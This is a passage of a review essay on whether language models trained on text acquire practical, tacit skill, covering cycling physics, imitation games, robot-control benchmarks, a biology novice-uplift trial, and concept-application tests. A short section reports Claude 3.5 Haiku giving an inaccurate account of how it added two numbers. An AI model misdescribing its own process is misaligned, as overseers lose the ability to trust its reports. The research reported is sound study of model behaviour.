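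Training a model only on old text does not give it a definite place in the past. Asked to write in the style of a particular year, Talkie's conversational version missed by an average of 12.6 years, usually by sounding too modern, probably because publishers printed more towards the end of the period. A century of text also includes several generations who disapproved of one another's manners. Underwood and colleagues would like to measure how the probability a model assigns to advice from a 1910 conduct book varies between decades, countries and kinds of writing. This might show, for example, that something still officially disreputable was already normal in novels. They think none of the models they tested is accurate enough for this yet.

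Even an accurate model would represent writers better than it represented everyone else. Yakura's and Underwood's teams both point out that published text comes disproportionately from educated and well-connected people. A larger corpus of the same kind would not change this. Writers describe other people, but from outside. A household cook in 1900 probably appears in print mostly in her employers' letters, in novels about families like theirs and in manuals that told servants how to behave. A model trained on these could learn a good deal about what employers expected of a cook, but much less about what cooks expected of each other.

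## Bodily and laboratory skill

Skills of the hand and the senses are the hardest kind of know-how to capture in text because people do not exercise them in writing. A household cook of 1900 could have written down what she expected of other cooks, but it is much less clear that she could have written down how she kneaded dough or how she knew by its feel when to stop.

Describing how to knead, advising a beginner whose dough is too sticky, and actually kneading are different skills. A tennis commentator can describe a serve he could never hit, and many good players are poor coaches.

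### The cyclist's rule

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out a rule by which cyclists stay upright. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right. The bicycle then follows a curve, and the centrifugal force pushes him back up. The slower he is going, the tighter the curve has to be. In symbols,

1/*r* = *g* tan *θ* / *v*²

where *r* is the radius of the curve, *θ* is how far the bicycle leans, *v* is its speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A rider who leans by 5 degrees at 5 metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, he needs one of about 7 metres.

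Polanyi pointed out that nobody can ride by this rule. A rider cannot measure his lean and calculate the turn while he is falling, and even if he could, he would still fall off, because the rule omits other things that matter in practice. Riders may also be wrong about what they do. Wilbur Wright, who ran a bicycle shop, asked dozens of riders how they turned left, and nearly all said they turned the handlebars to the left. In fact, a rider first turns them slightly to the right, which tips the bicycle to the left. Some riders agreed when he questioned them further.

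A written record of cycling could contain the physics, riders' accounts of their falls, and advice such as lowering the saddle until both feet reach the ground. That advice lets a beginner practise without getting hurt, even though it doesn't tell her how to balance.

The record could also include a log from instruments that measure the bicycle's lean, speed and steering a hundred times a second. Like a list of chess moves, the log would record performance, and a program with sensors and a motor might learn to steer from it. Engineers have built robots that ride bicycles, so a program can contain enough about balance for a machine to use. Collins similarly imagined a cyclist in gravity so weak that he would fall slowly enough to balance by following instructions. But ordinary writing about cycling contains a lot of advice and few instrument logs.

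### Fluent talk without the skill

Collins thinks that long conversation with specialists can make an outsider sound like one of them. In 2002, he and Robert Evans, another sociologist at Cardiff, proposed the term *interactional expertise* for this ability. Someone who has it can discuss the specialists' work as they do, including its problems and its jokes, but cannot do the work. Collins thinks this fluency is a large part of the foundation of practical skill and can sometimes replace practical experience.

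Collins and his colleagues tested the idea with *imitation games*. A judge from some group questions two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who is pretending to. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the pretender can talk as fluently as a member. Collins notes that the game only works for groups whose members share some tacit understanding, since anyone can pass as brown-haired by lying.

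In some early games, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and judges found them hard to detect. Judges more easily detected people who pretended to have perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, but most people seldom hear anyone discuss perfect pitch. Neither group had the ability it claimed, so this difference in exposure to talk is a good explanation of the results.

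Collins also tried to pass as a gravitational-wave physicist, in a test that Nature reported in 2006. He and a real physicist each answered seven questions about the field, and nine researchers compared the answers. Seven could not tell which set came from the physicist, and the other two thought Collins's did. He had studied these physicists for more than thirty years but had never built a detector.

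The test was small, with one pretender, seven questions and nine judges, and few outsiders have Collins's patience. Still, even two specialists preferred his answers, which is striking. This shows that he could describe the physics convincingly and perhaps advise on it, but not that he could align the lasers. The test is weaker evidence about text, because Collins learned mostly from conversations in which he could ask questions, and he had also visited the laboratories and seen the apparatus.

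### Colour without sight

People who have been blind from birth hear about colour throughout their lives but never see it. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that the blind adults in their study were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, but did not expect this of two cars. They also gave similar explanations and drew similar conclusions about invented objects. These results are close to the opposite of what John Locke thought, which was that a blind person might learn separate facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, without understanding colour.

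In an earlier study, members of the same team asked blind and sighted people about the appearance of animals. The two groups disagreed most about colour, although it is the easiest feature to put into words. The researchers concluded that blind people infer much of what they know about an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, instead of remembering descriptions.

These blind adults seem to have gained a general understanding of colour from conversation more reliably than they learned particular facts, perhaps because sighted people rarely mention that bananas are yellow. The largest version of GPT-3 did well on such facts, but it had read far more sentences about bananas than anyone hears in a lifetime.

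Blind people learn by handling bananas, smelling them and asking questions about them, as well as from language. But they could not have learned what they know about colour through any other sense. A blind gardener can explain why tomatoes turn red and advise a neighbour to wait until they do, but she has to judge her own by softness or smell when she picks them.

### Rating a flower by its smell

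With language models, researchers can compare many kinds of experience at once. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used existing ratings of about 4,442 English words from two large surveys, in which people rated each word on up to 18 scales. Seven scales covered general matters, such as how pleasant or exciting the word is. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it through movements of the legs, arms, mouth, torso or head. The word "flower", for example, has one rating for smell and another for movements of the torso.

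The researchers gave four models the same instructions. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. For each scale, they compared how well a model agreed with individual people and how well those people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no good evidence that the model did worse.

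| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 14 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Xu and colleagues also compared which words the models and people treated as similar. Pasta, for example, should be closer to noodles than to roses. For OpenAI's models, the correlation with people was about 0.2 lower on the movement scales than on the general ones, but only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales. For Google's models, the correlations on the sensory and movement scales were both well below those on the general scales and did not differ significantly from each other. The correlation therefore fell from the general to the sensory to the movement scales on average, but not for every model.

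The paper suggests that people may describe movements less often than sensations, or that understanding movement may depend more on having a body. More detailed writing about what people's legs are doing could help in the first case but not in the second.

Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4's ratings matched people's more closely than GPT-3.5's did, and the improvement was largest on the scales most closely linked to sight in people's own ratings. The link to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between scales, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. Agreement about touch also improved, which makes sense because people can often touch what they can see.

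But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its exposure to images, and its improvement on taste is hard to attribute to pictures because people's taste ratings had almost no correlation with their sight ratings. On taste, GPT-3.5 fell short of human agreement by 2.79 standard deviations, and GPT-4 by only 0.05. A more capable model may instead have learned more from what people write about food. Both models are also fairly old, so their failures may not reflect what is missing from text.

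All these ratings are descriptions. A model can correctly rate soup as something people experience by taste without having tasted it, and a poor rating for "torso" means only that the model predicted poorly how people answer an odd question. The study measures how much language conveys about bodily experience, which may be weak evidence of whether a model could give useful advice to someone working with her hands.

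### Novices at the laboratory bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested such advice in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to see whether language models would help untrained people carry out biology that could be misused. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of the time. Participants worked on five tasks for eight weeks without human guidance. The researchers told them what result to achieve but not how.

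The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models had looked much more useful on written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices answered biology problems on a computer, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts, who worked without models, on three of the four tests with expert scores. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

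The two studies used different tasks and participants, so the gap between their results does not measure how much is lost in moving from text to laboratory work. Several other details also make the laboratory result weaker support for Oakeshott than it seems.

One concerns cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing outside the body. The researchers had expected novices to find this difficult, because people traditionally learn from a mentor how to work cleanly and judge the health of cells by eye. But 55.3% of the people with only the internet succeeded, as did 68.8% of those with models. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 62.5% and 79.7%, a statistically significant difference. So most novices learned the skill without a mentor, though they had videos, a real laboratory and eight weeks to practise.

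The novices found other tasks much harder, partly because the models often gave wrong answers about which materials a task needed. A book can state that kind of information, so some of the failure came from wrong facts rather than a lack of manual skill. The novices were also poorly placed to notice these errors, because judging an answer takes some of the knowledge they were asking for.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey some laboratory skills better than written exchanges. That seems likely, although helpfulness ratings do not measure what people learned. Participants with models could also send them photographs, but 40% never did.

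The trial also does not rule out a useful effect. Forecasters had expected 12% of people without models and 27% of those with them to complete the core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial could not detect a modest difference. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A combined analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models dated from the summer of 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how much current ones would help.

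### Stopping the clock for a robot

In the laboratory, a person carried out the model's advice, so the result also depended on that person's manual skill. A robot lets researchers test whether the model can do the task itself, but they have to decide which parts of the task to leave to other software.

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave models several ways of controlling the same machines. These ranged from setting the force at each joint to giving instructions such as "forward" to a *pretrained controller*, a separate program that had already learned to coordinate the joints. Keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 corrections a second, and the models could supply fewer than one a second. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while the model decided what to do. This gave the model extra time to react, roughly as weak gravity does for Collins's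 cyclist.

Even with the extra time, no model got the humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. A simulated arm doesn't need to balance, but the best model controlling an arm step by step completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Several models kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds by writing a program to control it, but most of them did much worse when they chose each movement themselves. So a model may be able to write a usable rule for balance even if, like Polanyi's cyclist, it cannot balance by making each decision in turn.

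In some simple simulated games, the newer models usually did no better than older ones on the first attempt but improved more on later attempts. Part of what they had gained from training was an ability to learn from their mistakes.

Berman and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that the leading models could not control a humanoid without a pretrained controller. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported a test in which models directed a simulated humanoid of the same type, with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

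Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

The models acted by writing and running code, which Artificial Analysis describes as directly controlling the robot. They probably did not work out how to keep it upright themselves, since all of them walked perfectly, while the models tested in July could not get up. A ready-made controller for balance and walking would explain this. If the models had one, their scores mainly reflect decisions about where to go and what to do with the hands, and provide little evidence of the skill in Polanyi's example.

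The test also gave each model five practice episodes per task, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. A fresh run of the same model then started with those files and faced ten new scenes. Some of what was saved was code that could move the robot's arms without the new run having to interpret it.

### What pictures and further training add

Because the humanoid had a camera, its result cannot be credited to text alone. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. It succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder test of picking out objects when it guided the arms from camera images, but in only 25% at a simpler test when it chose from ready-made movements described in words. The ready-made movements themselves may partly explain the lower score, but the result at least shows that choosing actions from verbal descriptions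 was a poor substitute for watching the arms.

A Chinese news report, 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes another simulated test, in which blurred or partly blocked images lowered the scores of all four language models. They did better than specialised robot programs at following instructions and understanding space, but worse than the best such program at actions such as pouring and opening doors. In one task a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When instructed to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. This advice is easy to put into words and the model had very probably read it, but it applied the advice only after being instructed to.

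Other systems leave even more of the movement to existing software. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6 Astra tidy an unfamiliar kitchen by calling on ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. Astra chose which cartons to throw away and kept track of where things were. Because other programs produced the movements, this is better evidence that Astra can plan housework than that it can physically carry it out.

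Still, models are improving quickly at the movements too. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra try 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, thirty times each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time on average, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) puts language models first and second in the company's own ranking of robot-control systems, ahead of every program designed specifically for robots, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

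The amount of writing about T-shirts cannot have changed much in those two months. A better model might have extracted more from the same text, but new images or further training seem more likely to explain such a large jump. OpenAI has not published what Astra learned from, so outsiders cannot separate these causes. The results show that a general-purpose model can now do some manual tasks if it has a camera and, often, other software to handle part of the movement, but they do not show that it could have learned those tasks by reading.

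## Whether a text-trained model can do what it can describe

Describing and doing are easier to compare when both take place in writing. For example, anyone can ask a model what a haiku is, then ask it to write one. Failure at a physical task is harder to interpret, because when a robot drops a plate, the fault may be in its gripper or in the software that moves its arm rather than in the model's know-how.

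If models learned only summaries of skills from text, they should be better at stating rules than at following them, like Ryle's reader who has memorised a thousand recipes but cannot cook. If they also learned from records of performance, they should sometimes do well at things they explain badly. Researchers have found examples of both patterns.

### Good definitions and bad examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models first defined the concepts, correctly in 94.2% of cases. The researchers then checked whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could use it.

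| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near-rhyme) | About 27%, where guessing would give 50% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which a particular player has one best move, whatever the others do | 40% |
| Edit | Supply the missing part of a haiku | 40% |

The paper reports the first figure as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, so it does not mean 55% wrong.

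In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, said the word did not rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. In the paper's terms, an interpretation of a concept labels each possible example valid or invalid. A set of questions is a *keystone* if any human interpretation that is correct on those questions is correct everywhere. A model has *potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages in the Potemkin story, if its interpretation is correct on the keystone but not everywhere else. Such a model can pass an exam that reliably tests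 people and still misapply the concept.

These results fit the prediction about abridgments, but the researchers did not give people the same tasks. They use examples to argue that nobody who understood the concepts would make such mistakes. But teachers set exercises because pupils can recite definitions they cannot use. The paper partly answers this objection with a stricter test, which counts a concept as understood only if the model also classified several examples correctly. Models that passed did only modestly better on further examples.

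Rhyme may also be an unfair test of a model trained only on text. "Cough" and "though" look as if they should rhyme, and without audio the model has to learn from poems and pronunciation guides that they don't.

The models' self-contradictions are harder to explain away, because a model that had merely learned the wrong rule would have been consistent. Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce an example or a counterexample of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether that output was an example or a counterexample. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. But o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did so less than 2% of the time, so this fault was already far from universal in 2025.

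### Newer models and coloured grids

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, ran a similar test on five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used puzzles from ARC, a well-known collection. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Normally the solver then applies the rule to one new grid. The researchers added five tasks: writing a program that applies the rule, judging whether other pairs follow it, making a new pair, repairing a faulty one, and working backwards from a finished grid.

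On 400 published puzzles, the models got the normal task right 63–89% of the time but completed all five added tasks for only 21–58% of puzzles. Writing the program and judging pairs were the hardest tasks, and working backwards was the easiest. On 50 puzzles made for the study, the models wrote a correct program for 6–25% and worked backwards correctly for 29–71%.

The models were worse at stating the rule than at using it, which is the reverse of what we would expect from a reader of abridgments. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers ran each program on many grids and checked only one answer for working backwards. A program is also a much more exacting statement of a rule than a definition in English.

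The correct programs GPT-5.4 wrote were more reliable than the model itself. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which the model had passed all five added tasks and gave it ten new sets of questions for each puzzle. It made at least one mistake on 15 of the 20. Running the programs on up to 10,000 more grids never changed a result.

The paper also reports that when a model's program was right and its answer to another task was wrong, the answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. It presents this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. The figure adds little, because a wrong answer will nearly always contradict a correct rule. The models also did each task in a new conversation, without seeing their programs, so they may have worked out a different rule each time.

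A model does not always have to carry out a procedure it describes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that write a correct algorithm but make mistakes when they carry it out. They can avoid the mistakes by passing the algorithm to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The explicit summary is then enough, but only for a task that rules describe completely, unlike seasoning a dish to taste.

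### Stating the right move and making another

Researchers often call a similar failure in decision-making the *knowing-doing gap*. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 model on repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. The model was supposed to use a standard method that scores each option by its average payoff so far, plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried. It correctly worked out which option had the highest score 89% of the time, but did not reliably choose that option.

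In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), models played poker and wrote down their reasoning. In about a third of the mistakes studied, the model stated a correct rule and plausible figures, then made a decision that did not follow from them. The rule was to raise if the chance of winning exceeded the pot odds (the share of the final pot that a player must pay to stay in) by more than 0.05. With pot odds of 0.30 and a 0.54 chance of winning, a player should raise, but a model would typically describe the hand as marginal and only match the bet.

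Of these departures from the rule, 99.5% were toward caution. That looks more like a habit than a failure to connect words with actions. The habit could come from further training or from the way people write about poker.

The gap seems smaller in a medical test of more recent models. According to *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), in 3.1–9.1% of cases the models' reasoning mentioned the correct next step in a cancer patient's care but their decision did not follow it. This often happened when guidelines allowed two or three treatments and the model asked for more information instead of choosing. These figures may overstate the gap, since a model can list the right treatment among several without recognising it as the right one.

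Practice appears to help, which is consistent with Oakeshott's view. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports that, in a choice task like the one given to Gemma, a small model with further training acted on its correct reasoning 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size without that training. However, both models reasoned correctly in fewer than a fifth of the steps.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

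A model can do arithmetic correctly but explain its method wrongly. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added two numbers without writing out any steps. They traced which *features*, recognisable patterns in the model's internal numbers, contributed to the answer.

When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated a total somewhere near 92. Another path determined only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

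When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had found that the model used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do the sums without such guidance.

If so, the model learned the explanation from text that describes how to add, such as textbooks and teachers' answers, and the skill from text in which people had used addition, such as financial accounts, timetables and receipts. If it had learned addition only from the rule it recites, it would presumably have used that rule.

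The researchers also found that the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in text that never mentions addition. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. The feature also helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* was published in 1995, because the year is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

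Nobody compiled those tables and references to teach addition, but a model that can add will predict them better, and training rewards better prediction. This shows how records could teach a skill without explaining it, but it does not prove that the model first learned to add from such text.

There are several reasons to treat this evidence with caution. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short questions, and that its tools may distort what the researchers see. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also received further training, possibly on sums. The model's method is easy to put into words, as the description above shows, so this is not a case of a skill that can't be stated. People can also be just as wrong about their own skills. Wilbur Wright's cyclists misdescribed how they turned left, probably because they had learned to ride through practice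 but worked out their explanation by thinking about handlebars.

### Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense

Claude's method of adding looks like tacit knowledge, because the model uses a rule that it does not state. But Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge requires more. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding explains that Davies wanted the term to mean something between a rule written into a program and behaviour that merely fits a rule. The behaviour of a program that tells cats from dogs, for example, may fit both the rule that cats have pointed ears and the rule that cats have slit pupils, so behaviour alone may not reveal which rule the program uses, if either.

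Davies set three conditions.

- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something, as words do.
- *Causal systematicity*: one internal mechanism handles all the cases that belong together. If a model completes many different sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", the same mechanism should be responsible each time. A model that had memorised each sentence separately would fail this condition.
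- *Syntactic structure*: inputs of the same kind share an internal property that brings that mechanism into play.

Davies thought that such neural networks failed the last condition because they represent a word slightly differently in each context. The uses of "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" and "drinking coffee", for example, share no exact pattern. Budding replies that an exact match is unnecessary. Language models give related words similar lists of numbers, and she argues that this similarity is enough to activate the same mechanism.

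In her doctoral dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding finds the evidence for tacit knowledge in some models convincing but preliminary. Her main evidence comes from a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited single facts in GPT-J, an early language model. If one mechanism handles each fact, an edit should carry over to other wordings and leave unrelated facts alone. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the model should also answer Rome when the question is reworded, and should still place the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin. Most edits met both conditions, but some did not. Another team found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the method may not reliably locate a fact.

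Claude's feature for adding 6 and 9 seems to meet the causal condition at least as well. It handled both a plain sum and a journal reference, and replacing it changed the predicted date as arithmetic requires.

The causal condition also rules some things out. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), researchers could distinguish dangerous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly by reading the internal numbers of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The model's own answers identified only 45.1% of the dangerous cases. The paper describes this as a gap between what the model knows and what it does. On Davies's account, information that a researcher can read in a model is not tacit knowledge unless it also helps to produce the model's answers. (The paper puts the gap at 53 percentage points, but it subtracts a detection rate from a score for ranking cases, so that figure means little.)

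Davies's conditions all concern how a model works internally, so they do not show what the corpus contains. Many sentences state that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so a model's knowledge of this can be tacit only because of how the model stores and uses it. Conversely, a model might memorise thousands of good chess openings that no text explains, and Davies would not call this tacit knowledge of a rule. Budding could therefore be right even if every rule that models have learned was already in print.

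### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins, who thinks that much expert judgment passes between people in conversation, has also tested whether models can handle a question that nobody has written about. He and Thorne adapted the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant chooses one of three doors. One door hides a car and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers her the chance to switch to B. She should switch, because door A still has a one-in-three chance of hiding the car, which leaves B with a two-in-three chance.

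In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. It still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right. Collins and Thorne argue that the model had not become better at reasoning. They think that either it had learned the answer from online discussions of Fraser's puzzle or developers had added the answer by hand.

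To test this, Collins and Thorne needed a version of the Monty Hall problem that nobody had discussed. In April 2025 they told 20 models that the survivors of an apocalypse were playing the game, and asked whether the contestant should switch. All 20 advised switching. A few mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that it might change what the contestant wanted. All ten people whose replies the researchers kept considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car, and several mentioned milk or meat.

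Someone who wants a goat should stay with her first choice, which has a two-in-three chance of hiding one. Two of the ten people wrongly put the chance at 50%. Another proposed switching to C, where the goat was already in view. So the people were better than the models at seeing what the contestant might want, but worse at the standard calculation.

The models' training text almost certainly included the facts that goats give milk and that petrol runs out when society collapses, but the models failed to apply them to a puzzle with a famous answer. Collins and Thorne describe similar failures as *overshadowing*, in which a model repeats the standard answer because so much text contains it. When someone told GPT-4o that a dead cat had been put in a box with a radioactive isotope and asked how likely it was to be alive a day later, the model answered 50%, as if this were Schrödinger's thought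 experiment. These are failures to judge when a rule applies, and Oakeshott thought no rule could supply that judgment. They are weak evidence that the text lacked the relevant facts.

Ten people is a small sample, and Collins and Thorne had rejected four other replies, two that gave no reasons and two that disputed the solution to the original puzzle. If none of those four people had thought of the goat, the result would be ten out of 14 with them included. The 20 models were not independent, since half came from OpenAI or Google.

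The people also had a hint that the models lacked, because Collins and Thorne had just explained the ordinary puzzle and its solution to them. If someone explains a puzzle and then asks it again with an apocalypse added, the listener can infer, by Grice's maxim of quantity, that the apocalypse matters. This may account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it, since no model considered the goat.

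Collins and Thorne predicted that models would handle the puzzle differently within a year or two if people published and discussed it. But success on the same puzzle would not prove them right, because a model that had become better at noticing context would also pass. Researchers would need to keep inventing new versions and to give people and models the same instructions.

Collins had already tried one new version after ChatGPT learned to cope with the glass doors. He made the doors opaque again but had the goats defecate on their way in, which would show where they were. ChatGPT handled this perfectly, though how it did so, in the paper's words, "remains a puzzle". This is only one trial, but few people can have written about that version of the game, so the model seems to have learned something more general than the answer about glass. Beger and colleagues' results suggest the opposite,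 because no model completed all five added tasks on more than 8% of their new puzzles, though those puzzles were probably also harder.

### An answer that nobody had written

Collins and Thorne conclude that models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions that the written corpus does not discuss. AI's recent discoveries in mathematics are difficult to reconcile with a claim this broad. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which the mathematician Gil Kalai discussed that month in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...*

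The conjecture is about how many edges you must follow to get from one corner of a polyhedron to another. On a cube, three are always enough. The conjecture held that, for polyhedra in any number of dimensions, the number of edges needed never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of faces. The AI proved this false, and its proof passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

No text in the corpus can have contained this proof, but mathematicians had discussed the question for years. The disproof therefore shows that a model can find an answer that nobody has written, which is different from noticing an unfamiliar consideration such as the value of a goat.

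Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call *hypernormal* science, in which researchers agree so fully on assumptions and procedures that progress only requires solving set puzzles. They give molecular biology as an example and accept that machines could contribute to it. Mathematics is similar in one way, since a program can check whether a proof is valid. But they say hypernormal science needs only time and resources, not creativity, which is an odd description of the Hirsch conjecture, a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If the exception covers that conjecture, it probably covers much other research whose results a program can check. Their claim would then apply mainly to questions where part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a good answer.

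The disproof is nevertheless poor evidence of what text alone can teach, because models can practise mathematics as they do programming. A program can check many answers, and OpenAI has trained its reasoning models by reinforcement learning since 2024. Such a model may have attempted far more problems than any mathematician could in a lifetime before anyone gives it an open one. It may then make many attempts at the open problem and discard the ones that fail.

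A model given further training on mathematical problems also learns from its own attempts, which no human wrote. This also weakens Collins and Thorne's claim that models seem to be getting cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer" and writing down more of what they know. They accept elsewhere in the paper that better training can improve a model, so "only" is too strong.
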